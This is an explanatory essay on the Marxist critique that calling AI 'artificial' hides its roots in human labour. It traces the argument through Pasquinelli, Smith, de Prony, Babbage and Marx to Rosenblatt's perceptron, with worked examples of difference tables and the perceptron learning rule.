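# AI as a Product of the Division of Labour: The Critique of the Word "Artificial"

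## What does the critique of the word "artificial" claim?

The critique of the word "artificial" claims that the word hides the origins of artificial intelligence (AI) in human work. Some critical theorists of technology, drawing on Marx, hold that AI grows out of the way people divide and coordinate their work, and that companies build it from data, labour and skill that many people supply. In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) argue that the adjective "artificial" carries "the myth of the technology's autonomy". It suggests alien minds that reproduce themselves inside computers, independently of the society around them.

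According to the critique, the myth attributes autonomy to the wrong thing and so obscures two developments. One is the growing independence of technology companies. People who worry that machines are slipping out of control have less reason to ask who controls these companies, which gather data across borders faster than public institutions can respond. In 2019, for instance, the artist Adam Harvey showed that face recognition datasets contained photographs of people who had never agreed to be included, and Stanford, Duke and Microsoft withdrew theirs only after the scandal.

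The other development concerns the workers who label images, check results and step in when the software fails. The public rarely hears of them. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for this labour, and Pasquinelli and Joler adopt it. But Pasquinelli and Joler speak of the vanishing of workers' *autonomy*, which is a stronger complaint. Workers bring their own judgement and initiative to a job, and describing the machine as the intelligent party leaves these out along with the labour.

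Critics call the effect of the word "artificial" mystification, a way of presenting something that hides the social relations behind it. The obvious example is the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player inside the cabinet. Amazon later gave the name to its platform for small online jobs, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, called the people who do them "Artificial Artificial Intelligence".

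Pasquinelli and Joler counter the myth with the thesis that "the origin of machine intelligence is the division of labour" and that its main purpose is to automate labour. They argue that models learn from records of things people did, so every training dataset is implicitly a diagram of how people divide their work. Pictures for image recognition record what drivers, guards and supervisors look at on the job. Scientific datasets depend on people planning experiments and running laboratories. "Labour" here broadly includes social, cultural and scientific production, so a holiday photograph on a website counts as well as a radiologist's report.

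### How the argument developed

Matteo Pasquinelli, who teaches philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, has given the argument its fullest form. In an early version, published in a museum catalogue as *Artificial Intelligence, or the Demonization of Mental Labor*, Pasquinelli (2018) described AI as a long process in which social conventions, collective knowledge, personal data and individual labour crystallise into privately owned algorithms. He thought then that "machine learning" would be a more accurate name. Two years later, he and Joler no longer accepted that name either, because a machine "learns nothing" in the sense in which a person does; it maps a statistical distribution of numbers.

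The 2020 essay was a manifesto with a large diagram. Pasquinelli (2023) made the historical case in *The Eye of the Master*, which runs from Charles Babbage's calculating engines and Marx's writings on machinery to the first neural networks. Its central idea, the labour theory of automation, is that people design machines by copying a division of labour that already exists. The book won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, which goes to books in the Marxist tradition. Critics complained that he had neglected the role of profit, and he defended a combined theory of labour and value in a reply in e-flux (2024).

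He developed this argument further in the prize lecture in London on 7 November 2025. In the written version, *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) acknowledges that the book dealt mostly with the labour theory of automation. He wants to combine that theory with three others, which explain automation by social conflict, the measurement of work and the pursuit of value. He still argues that automation, including AI, "is never autonomous", because models need fresh data to keep up with a changing society.

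Engineers call a system "autonomous" if it can carry out a long task without step-by-step supervision. In these texts, Pasquinelli uses the word for a system that could exist and keep working apart from society. In the summary of the book on his website, he dismisses the idea that AI may one day become autonomous or sentient as "pure fantasy".

### The view under attack

His opponents see AI as a quest "to solve intelligence". They believe that there is such a thing as intelligence in general, whether it lies in the logic of thought or in the circuitry of the brain, and that the field's aim is to reproduce it in another material. They see human data and labour as means to that end. They can grant that people wrote the texts a model learns from, much as people wrote the books a child learns from, and still deny that the resulting intelligence copies how those people organise their work.

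Official definitions of AI also tend to focus on what a system does. *Artificial Intelligence as Socio-Historical Formation* (Ayoub, 2026) reviews several definitions. The European Commission's expert group defines AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, that people design and that pursues a complex goal by perceiving its environment through data, interpreting the data and deciding on the best action. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Neither definition mentions whose work the data record.

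Ayoub observes that most people who try to define AI agree that "artificial" means only that a man-made system performs the action, but disagree about "intelligence". Pasquinelli and Joler attack both words, but they attach the myth of autonomy to "artificial". They object to what the word suggests, since its dictionary sense already refers to human makers. The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov shifted the question in a similar way in 1966. He argued that Western technicians had become entangled in the problem of man and machine because they had posed it badly, and that it was a problem of the relation between people, mediated by machinery.

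### How training works

Most AI systems today come from a three-part procedure. Pasquinelli and Joler compare it to looking through an optical instrument, where the training data are the object, the learning algorithm is the instrument, and the model is the resulting picture.

Before a system can recognise dogs in photographs, somebody has to make the data. Photographers take pictures, cameras turn them into files, researchers gather the files in a common format, and workers label each one "dog" or "no dog". ImageNet, the collection on which neural networks had their breakthrough in 2012, was made this way. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began it in 2006. Her team downloaded millions of pictures from services such as Flickr and Google, took the categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a few cents a task to label the pictures.

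The model starts as a large set of numbers (the parameters) with more or less arbitrary values. The learning algorithm feeds in a picture, the model returns a score for "dog", and the algorithm compares the score with the label. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made the error smaller, and moves the parameter a small step in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and each new value is the old value minus a small multiple of the slope of the error. After a great many such steps, the model scores well even on pictures that were not used in training, which a model that had merely memorised its examples would fail to do. Language models are first trained in the same way, except that nobody has to label the text, because the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the algorithm compares the prediction with what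 comes next in the text.

Training produces a file of numbers. Pasquinelli and Joler report that Inception v3, a Google network for image recognition, was trained on about 150 gigabytes of pictures, while the finished model is 92 megabytes, about 1,600 times smaller. Users deal only with the model, so they never see the photographs, and the file doesn't contain the names of the people who took or labelled them.

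### The Marxian terms

Pasquinelli describes this process mostly in terms taken from Marx. In a hypothetical accounts office, one clerk reads the incoming invoices and types in the figures, a second checks the totals, and a third approves payment. This is a division of labour, which means splitting a job, or all of a society's work, into tasks that different people do.

A social form is a pattern of relations between people that gives a thing its shape and role. Checking a bill for a friend and checking one at the office are the same activity, but the office work has the form of wage labour because the firm buys the hours, sets the pace and keeps the result. To call AI a social form is to say that such relations shape what it is, along with the circuits and the equations.

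The clerk's checking this morning is living labour. Dead labour is past work that now exists as machines and materials, such as the office's printed forms, its software and the ten years of corrected invoices in its archive. Pasquinelli describes making an AI model in these terms, as transforming living knowledge into machine knowledge.

An office can pay five hundred suppliers a day, which no single clerk could do. Marx called cooperating workers, taken as one productive body, the collective worker (in German *Gesamtarbeiter*, which Pasquinelli sometimes translates as "general worker"). Pasquinelli extends the term to drivers, delivery riders and users of online services all over the world, whose joint patterns of activity a large model can capture. Marx had earlier written of the general intellect, the shared knowledge of a society considered as a productive force. Rob Lucas, in New Left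 Review's *Unlearning Machines*, recounts that Marx put this idea aside and turned to social coordination because stressing the mental side of work risked setting a "labour aristocracy" apart from everyone else.

Know-how, a term that is not specifically Marxian, is practical skill that people often use without being able to state it as rules. The second clerk can spot a dubious invoice at a glance but may not be able to say how. Pasquinelli uses the example of driving, which follows both the traffic code and an unwritten local code, so driving in Mumbai differs from driving in Oslo. The makers of a self-driving car have to build both codes into the machine, and the unwritten one is harder to build in.

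### Four claims

Pasquinelli makes several claims that he seldom separates. In a single passage of the 2018 essay, he says that AI crystallises collective knowledge and labour, imitates an earlier division of labour, and ends up as private property. The labels used here to distinguish these claims are not his.

The design claim is that AI's design comes from the division of labour. In the book, Pasquinelli puts this strongly, writing that social intelligence "shapes the very design of AI algorithms from within". The dependence claim is that AI cannot work without collective data, labour and know-how. Pasquinelli is also categorical here, writing that "workers are needed (and always will be)". The concealment claim is that calling AI "artificial" hides its social origin.

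The entitlement claim, that people whose work AI absorbs have a claim on it, is the least explicit. In *Review of The Eye of the Master*, Levant reads the book as pointing towards workers reclaiming the fruits of their collective knowledge. The book's concluding chapter, which e-flux republished, reports a growing movement to turn the data monopolies into public services. It also calls for changes to the wage system and property rights, but does not specify who would be owed what.

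Each of the four claims can be true where another is false. Suppose a programmer automates an accounts office by writing a separate routine for each clerk's task. One routine reads the figures from electronic forms, another checks the totals, and a third releases the money. The design claim is true of this program. But the program runs without any record of past invoices and without a clerk at hand, so on a natural reading the dependence claim is false. A defender of the dependence claim could fairly answer that the clerks' know-how went into the program when it was written. But needing people's know-how once is different from needing a continuing supply of it, and the defender has to say which is meant.

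Now suppose the firm buys a general-purpose neural network, designed by engineers who never saw an accounts office, and trains it on the ten years of corrected invoices. The network could not do the job without those records, so dependence holds, but the network's layout is not based on the three desks.

Whether the firm conceals anything depends on what it tells people. If it prints on every payment notice that the software learned from the work of its clerks, it misleads nobody, though the network depends on the clerks as much as before. The firm could also mislead people about the desk-for-desk program by advertising it as a mind that taught itself. Facts about the machine can't establish that the clerks are entitled to anything without a premise about fairness or rights. If the clerks sold the records at a price they still think fair, they may have no further claim, however indispensable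 the records are, but if the firm simply took the records, the clerks may well have a claim even if the firm prints the notice.

Pasquinelli would object to one step in this argument, the claim that nobody sat at a desk and designed the trained network. In his concluding chapter, he describes industrial machines and statistical models as both imitating an outside arrangement of tasks and relations, which a model comes to do by trial and error during training. On that reading, the three clerks' work would be in the parameters even though no engineer put it there. "Design" may therefore mean either the architecture that engineers choose or the pattern that training leaves in the parameters, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

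## How can a division of labour become a machine?

Industrial machines had no parameters to train, so the design claim about them can only be about what their builders put in. The best historical case for it comes from arithmetic. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of mathematical tables like factory work. In the 1820s the English mathematician Charles Babbage set out to build a machine to do the work of de Prony's least trained staff. Both men cited Adam Smith's description of a pin workshop.

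### Smith's pin-makers

In *Of The Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith describes ten men who could together make about 48,000 pins a day. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through some eighteen operations. Smith thought that none of them could have made twenty a day working separately and without training.

Adam Smith argued that the division of labour increases output partly because workers get more practice and save the time spent changing tasks, and partly because it leads to the invention of machines. Somebody who spends all day on one simple operation is likely to look for an easier way of doing it. In the first steam engines, for example, a boy had to open and shut a valve each time the piston rose or fell. One boy, who wanted to play with his friends, tied a string from the valve's handle to another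 part of the engine so that the valve worked without him.

Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini (2024), in *AI at Work*, credit Smith with recognising that people invent machines mostly by imitating the organisation of tasks in the workplace. Smith makes a narrower claim, that having only one task helps a worker invent machines because he gives it his whole attention. The boy's string imitates what the boy did, not how the engine's crew divided their work. Smith also attributes inventions to the makers of machines and to "philosophers or men of speculation", who observe everything and can therefore combine things that seem to have nothing in common.

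### De Prony's logarithm workshop

The logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so astronomers and surveyors used printed tables of logarithms to avoid long multiplications. When revolutionary France adopted decimal measures, it also divided the right angle into a hundred parts instead of ninety, which made the old trigonometric tables useless. The government asked de Prony, who ran the national land survey (the Cadastre), for new tables that would surpass any made before, and for the logarithms of all numbers up to 200,000.

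In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an 1824 speech, de Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the tables with existing methods. Then he came across Smith's book in a second-hand shop, opened it at the chapter on pins, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

De Prony divided his staff into three sections. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into figures and filled in the top line of each hundred-line sheet. Seventy or eighty other people filled in the remaining ninety-nine lines by addition and subtraction alone, each doing 900 to 1,000 operations a day. The only other skill they needed was writing figures legibly. De Prony reckoned that at most 1 per cent of the numbers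 came from formulas and the rest from this "manufacturing procedure". The workshop did every calculation twice, and he noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with "the most limited intelligence".

Historians have questioned parts of this story. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, went through the staff lists and concluded that the workshop probably never had more than 20 or 25 human computers (people who calculated for a living). De Prony's own figure grew over the years, reaching 150 to 200 by 1832. Roegel is also unsure whether the bookshop story is true. De Prony's report of 1801 doesn't mention Smith, and the later version has de Prony already teaching at the École Polytechnique, which did not yet exist.

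A smaller staff makes little difference to the design claim. It matters more that, as Roegel also observes, de Prony's clerks all did the same operation, whereas each man in Smith's workshop did a different one. De Prony had divided the work between grades of mathematical training, but had hardly divided it within the largest grade.

### How addition replaces multiplication

The clerks needed so little arithmetic because of the method of differences. With the formula x² + x + 41, for example, someone calculates the first few values directly, then subtracts each value from the next to get the first differences, and each first difference from the next to get the second differences.

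| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

The second difference is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the value by 2x + 2, and that amount grows by 2 at every step. To continue the table, a clerk adds 2 to the last first difference, which gives 10, and adds 10 to the last value, which gives 71. The formula also gives 25 + 5 + 41 = 71. The next first difference is 12 and the next value is 83. The clerk can do all this without squaring anything or knowing that there is a formula.

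Any formula built from whole powers of x has constant differences at some level. If the highest power is x³, the third differences are constant. Logarithms have no constant difference at any level, but over a short stretch of the table the higher differences change so little that a calculator can treat one of them as fixed. De Prony's calculators therefore worked out fresh starting values at regular intervals, and the clerks filled in the values between them.

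Choosing those starting values took care because small errors grow. Each second difference feeds into the first differences and, through them, into every later value. Roegel calculates that over the 200 steps between two starting values in the logarithm table, an error in the second difference is multiplied by 19,900 in the final value, and an error in the third difference by 1,313,400. Someone other than the clerks therefore had to decide how many digits to carry in each column.

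For this reason, Daston (2017) argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that the seven or eight people in the middle deserve more attention than the clerks. They broke a difficult formula into steps simple enough for anyone, or a machine, to carry out. She calls this ability "analytical intelligence" and regards it as a managerial skill.

### The Difference Engine

In 1822 Babbage wrote to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, proposing a machine to calculate and print tables, and cited de Prony's workshop. The machine would replace the clerks, but people with mathematical training would still have to prepare the work.

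Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, explains the principle with three clocks, A, B and C. Each has a single hand and a dial with a thousand divisions, and strikes the number its hand points to when someone pulls its string. Each stroke of B moves A's hand forward one division, and each stroke of C moves B's hand forward one division. To produce the table above, the operator sets A to 41 and both B and C to 2. Clock A strikes 41, then B strikes twice and moves A to 43, and C strikes twice and moves B to 4. On the next round, A strikes 43, B strikes four times and moves A to 47, and C strikes twice and moves B to 6. Writing down the numbers that A strikes produces the table.

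The engine had a column of figures for the values and one for each order of difference. It could only add, but that was enough, because subtraction can be done by addition. On a machine with ten digits, adding 9,999,999,983 has the same effect as subtracting 17, because there is no eleventh digit to hold the leading 1 of the result.

By 1832 Babbage had a working portion of the Difference Engine, about a ninth of the whole, and saw "no room to doubt" that the rest would succeed, but he never completed it. Daston writes that it remained a party entertainment and that the Analytical Engine, his more ambitious later project, remained a dream. An unfinished machine can still be evidence of where its inventor got the idea, but no engine of Babbage's ever took over the work of an office like de Prony's.

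It is unclear how much of the engine's design Babbage took from de Prony's workshop. The engine's columns correspond to the columns on a clerk's sheet, all of which a single clerk filled in, and not to different workers. The method was also older than the workshop. Roegel notes that Henry Briggs had used special cases of the underlying formula in his logarithm tables of 1624. Babbage wanted tables without mistakes, and Roegel writes that de Prony's methods directly influenced his ideas "or at least, they added nicely" to his plans.

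De Prony did contribute something that mathematics alone could not. He had shown that people who didn't understand the calculation could carry it out reliably, and he had separated their share of the work from the rest, so Babbage knew exactly which part the machine should take over. The design claim therefore holds for the engine's job, but only weakly for its internal arrangement.

Babbage also had to get the machine built. De Prony's sheets showed which additions it had to perform, but making wheels that would perform them required an engineer's know-how, which came from a different trade. The historian Simon Schaffer, whose work Daston recommends, has written about Babbage's long and bitter conflict with Joseph Clement, the engineer he employed to make the engines.

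### Babbage's two principles

Babbage toured factories and workshops for years, and his 1832 book contains two general principles about the division of labour. One is an early statement of the labour theory of automation. A worker who only turns metal on a lathe will discover the angle at which the tool cuts most cleanly, and will think of fixing the tool at that angle. He also needs to move it slowly and in a straight line, which suggests using a screw, and the resulting device is the sliding-rest. Once each operation has its own simple tool, "the union of all these tools, actuated by one moving power" makes a machine. Babbage thought that workmen were probably the best at devising the tools, but that combining them required knowledge of machinery and the ability to make mechanical drawings.

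His own book contains a good test of this theory, an American machine for making pins. Its inventor copied some of the workers' operations and made the slowest one unnecessary. Like the human pin-makers, the machine grinds the point in two stages, on a coarse mill and then on a finer one. But it forms the head by squeezing the end of the pin's own wire into a conical hollow, so there is no separate head to attach. In the English workshops, a boy wound thin wire into a spiral, a man cut the spiral into heads, and women and children hammered the heads on. The hammering alone took four of the 7.7 hours of work in a pound of pins.

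The other principle is that an employer who divides a job can save money by buying exactly the amount of each grade of skill the job needs. It is now called the Babbage principle, although Babbage found that the Italian economist Melchiorre Gioja had stated it in 1815. Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work at 10 an hour and eight hours of unskilled work at 3. With one skilled and one unskilled worker, it costs 20 + 24 = 44. If one skilled worker does everything, it costs 100, even if the work takes no longer, because the employer pays the skilled rate for all ten hours.

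Babbage did the same sum for pins. A pound of them cost 12.87 pence in wages when ten people shared the work, and would have cost 46.14 pence if the best-paid man had done it all at the same speed. That is about 3.6 times as much, although Babbage writes three and three-quarters. He treated wages as a measure of skill, which his own figures make doubtful. For instance, a man who tinned pins earned six shillings a day, while the woman who worked beside him earned three.

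These principles can conflict, a difficulty that Babbage doesn't discuss. Dividing the work makes the easy part simple enough for a machine, but it also makes that part cheap. In the example, a machine that took over the eight easy hours would save at most 24, compared with up to 80 if a skilled worker had been doing everything. Babbage remarked that labour like that of de Prony's clerks "can always be purchased at an easy rate". So a division of labour can show an engineer what to build without giving an employer a reason to buy it. Critics who explain automation by the pursuit of profit start from this problem.

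### What Marx took from Babbage

In 1847 Marx used Babbage's definition of the machine against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who thought of machinery as the opposite of the division of labour. Marx thought machinery was the division of labour put back together. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, follows the idea through Marx's later manuscripts. The main passage is in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks from the winter of 1857–58. There Marx writes that some machines come from applying mechanical and chemical laws that scientists have discovered, while others come from analysing work through the division of labour. He thought most machinery had arisen in the second way. This analysis makes the workers' operations more and more mechanical, "so that at a certain point a mechanism can step into their places".

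Marx acknowledged the scientific route. He wrote that it opens up once large industry has reached a higher stage and drawn all the sciences into its service, and that "invention then becomes a business". His claim was about what usually happens, so one machine that came out of a laboratory doesn't refute it, though a large enough number would.

Marx also extended Babbage's account. In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he wrote that Babbage was right "in one sense" that a machine unites simple tools, and added that the simple tools themselves arise out of the division of labour. In *Capital* (1867), he applied the same reasoning to steam. The steam engine had existed since the late seventeenth century without causing an industrial revolution. Marx argued that manufacturers needed an engine stronger than human muscle only once they had machines that worked many tools at once, and that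 this need changed the engine.

Marx adopted Babbage's cost principle but reversed its point of view. Babbage wrote for factory owners, and in his statement of the principle the "master manufacturer" divides the work and buys the skill. Marx put the collective worker in the master's place. The workers together have all the strength, skill and attention that a product requires, though no individual does. The title of Pasquinelli's book, *The Eye of the Master*, refers to the owner's perspective. In the chapter that e-flux republished, Pasquinelli writes that Marx overturned this perspective.

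Pasquinelli writes that machines embody "the analytical intelligence of collective labour" and cites Daston for the term. But Daston used the term for the people who planned the work, and the clerks in de Prony's workshop planned nothing. Marx's picture fits Smith's boy and Babbage's lathe worker better, since they improved their own tools. In the case of calculation, which is the closest to computing, the machine imitates work as managers had arranged it.

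### From general intellect to collective worker

Marx used the phrase "general intellect" only once in the *Grundrisse*, in English, and later readers have proposed sources as remote as Aristotle and Rousseau. Pasquinelli traces the phrase to William Thompson, a utopian socialist who published *Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* in 1824. Thompson complained that society stunted the general intellect of the whole community by denying women the knowledge that men had. He also argued that factories kept workers ignorant of how the machinery worked, so that knowledge became "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it".

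Marx quotes that last remark in a footnote to *Capital*, so he knew the book. It is less certain that he took the phrase from it, because other people were also using the phrase. In 1828, during a campaign for popular education, *The London Magazine* wrote of the "general intellect of this country". Thompson is the most likely source, because he and Marx share the argument as well as the words.

In the *Grundrisse*, Marx concluded from this that if machines embodying a society's science come to produce most of its wealth, hours of work no longer measure that wealth. Capitalism still measures it in hours, and Marx thought this contradiction could blow capitalism's foundations "sky-high".

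*Capital* contains neither the phrase nor the prediction. By then Marx had worked out how employers gain from better machinery. Suppose workers need six hours of a ten-hour day to produce the equivalent of their wages, and the employer keeps the product of the other four. If machines make food and clothing cheaper, five hours may cover the wages, and the employer keeps the product of five. Marx called this gain relative surplus value. On this account, accumulated knowledge can strengthen capitalism instead of destroying it.

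Pasquinelli adds political reasons to the worry about a labour aristocracy. Thompson and another socialist, Thomas Hodgskin, had put mental labour first, and Marx thought this celebrated the gifted artisan and the ingenious inventor. Everyone can also support a campaign for knowledge and education, so it is a poor way to rally one class against another. Marx avoided both problems with the idea of the collective worker. He located intelligence in the way people cooperate, which anyone who studies a factory can observe, and he included the boy who wound the wire as well as the engineer.

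### Braverman and Alquati on workers' knowledge

Babbage's importance for Marx was forgotten until the American Marxist Harry Braverman rediscovered it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman named the Babbage principle and connected it with Taylorism, the "scientific management" that the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century. As Pasquinelli summarises Braverman's analysis in his Deutscher lecture, Taylor wanted managers to collect the workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules. He wanted "all possible brain work" moved from the shop floor to a planning department, which would give each worker written instructions, at least a day in advance, for everything he was to do.

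This supplies a missing step between Babbage and modern automation. An engineer can't easily copy skill that exists only in a machinist's hands, but once a planning department has written it down as a sequence of steps, much of the engineer's work is done. It also confirms that a machine may copy a division of labour that managers imposed. The historian David Noble thought that Braverman treated the labour process too deterministically, and gave more weight to conflict between workers and employers.

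Braverman also argued that industrial science owed more to the organisation of work than the organisation of work owed to science. He cited the steam engine, which engineers built before physicists had a theory of heat to explain it. The example shows that practice can precede science, but it isn't enough to support his argument because it doesn't show that the engine copied a division of labour.

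In the early 1960s, the Italian Marxist Romano Alquati studied what workers do that the rules don't specify. He did research with workers at Olivetti, one of the first computer factories in the world, and distinguished two flows of information. Management gathers control information and uses it to direct production. Workers add valorising information through constant small judgements and measurements. For example, a fitter who finds that a part is slightly too tight files it down and adjusts the next one. His instructions don't specify by how much, so whether the finished machine works depends on his judgement.

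Alquati later distinguished information that firms store in archives from information that they build into methods and machines. Pasquinelli sees the archived information as preparing the ground for AI, though the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, needs a separate argument. Alquati adds to Babbage the idea that workers produce usable knowledge even when somebody else has planned their tasks. This partly answers the objection from de Prony's workshop, but less well for the clerks, whose additions required almost no judgement.

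### Machines with a different origin

Blaise Pascal tried to sell an adding machine in the 1640s, more than a century before Smith described the pin workshop, and he designed it without an office of specialised clerks as a model. A defender of the design claim can reply that such machines long remained expensive curiosities. The Arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820, sold only 500 copies between 1821 and 1865, but by 1910 about 18,000 were in use, many of them in insurance companies and other offices that did a lot of routine calculation. Daston, who gives these figures, describes how much reorganisation such machines required. The division of labour may well explain why the machines spread, but this doesn't explain their design.

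The machines often didn't calculate as people did. Daston describes one that multiplied by treating numbers as sums of powers of ten instead of by repeated addition. Different makes used different procedures, and users had to adapt their work to the machine.

The British *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for navigators, introduced machines around 1930 and then divided its labour more finely. Before the change, its superintendent could ask one man to "do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished table four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people shared the same job and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions.

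The superintendent expected to spend about £607 to calculate the Moon's positions with a rented punched-card machine, including the wages of the women who punched the cards, compared with £500 a year by the old method. Overall, though, the new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper, partly because the office replaced experienced computers with lower-paid women. The Babbage principle still applied, even where the machine had not copied anybody's division of labour.

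Georges Bolle, who introduced similar machines in the accounts department of a French railway, summed up his experience as "first organize, then mechanize". He was planning the work around machines that already existed, and their inventors had not learned how to build them from his clerks. His experience is therefore not an example of the labour theory of automation, although his summary sounds like it.

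Some inventions owe still less to an earlier arrangement of tasks. The electric telegraph, which Marx lists among the products of human industry, took over work that messengers had done. But its inventors relied on laboratory discoveries about electric currents and magnets, and nothing in the wire and the receiver resembles the way couriers divided up a route. Marx's remark about invention becoming a business allows for such inventions, which he expected of mature industry. By the early twentieth century, large electrical and chemical firms ran their own research laboratories to produce them.

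## Do neural networks also come from the division of labour?

Babbage's engines followed fixed rules, whereas most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training. Histories of the field usually trace these networks to the study of the brain. If they are right, the labour theory of automation could be true of calculating machines but not of AI. Pasquinelli offers a different history that centres on the perceptron, a network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. Rosenblatt wrote at length about where his ideas came from, so parts of this history can be checked against his own account.

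### Neurons as switches

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts published a simplified model of the nerve cell. *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1961) lists their assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at about the same time, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. The only delay that matters occurs where a signal passes from one neuron to the next, and the wiring never changes.

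Neurons of this kind can do logic. Suppose a neuron has incoming connections from A and B. If it needs both to be active, it fires for "A and B". If it needs only one, it fires for "A or B". If A excites it and B inhibits it, it fires for "A but not B". The main result, as the mathematician John von Neumann summed it up, is that if someone can define a response to inputs completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some network of these neurons will produce it.

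But somebody has to supply the definition and work out the wiring. Rosenblatt thought this approach had stalled, because nobody had a complete description of any animal's behaviour and because a single wrong connection could disable some of the resulting designs. Brains seemed to him much less exact. He preferred to start with a network whose connections were largely random and find out what it could learn to do.

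This difference matters for the labour theory because, on Babbage's account, people must break a job down into simple operations before a machine can take it over. A network of the 1943 type needs the same sort of analysis, but a perceptron does not. Nobody has to explain how people tell an E from an F, as long as somebody can say which letter is which.

### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt first simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. His team fed it punched cards marked on the left or the right, and after fifty trials it could tell the two kinds apart. The purpose-built version, the Mark I Perceptron, was ready in 1960. Its camera had a grid of 20 by 20 photoreceptors, with fixed connections to 512 association units. Each association unit added up the signals it received and switched on if the sum exceeded a threshold. These units were connected to eight response units, which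 gave the machine's answer.

Each connection to a response unit had a weight, a number that determined how strongly the signal counted. A potentiometer, like the one that controls a radio's volume, held each weight. Training changed only these 512 × 8 = 4,096 weights.

Let a₁ be 1 if the first association unit is on and 0 if it is off, let w₁ be the weight of its connection to a particular response unit, and so on for the others. The response unit switches on if

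w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ > θ,

where θ is its threshold. The trainer then compares the response with the correct one, writing 1 for on and 0 for off, and the machine adjusts each weight by the rule

new w = old w + (correct response − actual response) × a.

If the response was correct, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, every active connection gains 1 if the unit stayed off when it should have come on, and loses 1 if it came on when it should have stayed off.

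For example, a response unit might have only four association units and a threshold of 2. It should turn on for a card with a square on the left and stay off for a card with a square on the right. The left card activates units 1, 2 and 3, and the right card activates units 3 and 4. The weights start at 1, 2, −1 and 3.

| | Weights | Sum for left card | Sum for right card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, −1, 3 | 2: off (wrong) | 2: off (correct) |
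| After correcting for the left card | 2, 3, 0, 3 | 5: on (correct) | 3: on (wrong) |
| After correcting for the right card | 2, 3, −1, 2 | 4: on (correct) | 1: off (correct) |

The first correction makes the answer for the right card wrong, because both cards activate unit 3, and the second correction fixes it. If some set of weights gives the correct answer for every example, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

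Sometimes there is no such set. Suppose a response unit has two association units and should come on when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must then exceed the threshold, but their sum must not. The unit must also stay off when both association units are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. But if two numbers each exceed a threshold of zero or more, so does their sum. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of such limits in 1969, and funding for neural networks largely stopped.

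Networks with more layers of adjustable connections can avoid the problem. Rosenblatt expected them to be more powerful, but nobody at the time had an efficient way to train them. The designs that later succeeded at recognising images borrowed from biology again. Pasquinelli himself traces them from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, through Kunihiko Fukushima's "neocognitron" of 1980 and Yann LeCun's network of 1989, to the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

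### The labour of perception

Pasquinelli's rival history begins with the job the perceptron was supposed to do. Factory machines had taken over manual work, and Babbage wanted his engines to take over calculation. The perceptron, in Pasquinelli's view, was a first attempt to automate "the labour of perception, or supervision", the work of watching over machines, workplaces and assembly lines. The book's title refers to the master's eye, which once did that work.

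There is good evidence for the first half of that phrase. The US Navy, which paid for most of the project, wanted a machine that could classify targets, such as enemy ships, in radar, sonar and photographs. In 1961 Albert Murray published an article on using perceptrons to interpret photographs. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book that combines poems with biography, reproduces a diagram from his 1960 report on the subject. Interpreting photographs was already a job, and the Navy hoped to hand some of that work to a machine.

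The second half is weaker, because someone who looks for ships in aerial photographs isn't supervising anyone. Pasquinelli connects the two activities through the general idea that looking is work and also organises work, but he doesn't show that Rosenblatt or the Navy had factory supervision in mind. Rob Lucas, in New Left Review, calls the attempt to tie the perceptron to the division of labour through supervision "less well-developed" than the rest of the book. He allows that Pasquinelli may have a point "at the most abstract level" in placing today's AI in a longer history of machines taking over the intelligence that used to be part of people's work.

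Rosenblatt gave a different account of his purpose. He wrote in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", not an invention for recognising patterns. He had started by looking for a mechanism to explain the psychologist Karl Lashley's evidence that memories are spread through the brain's cortex and that one part of it can often stand in for another. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the machine had come from "a search for an understanding of the physical mechanisms" behind human experience and intelligence.

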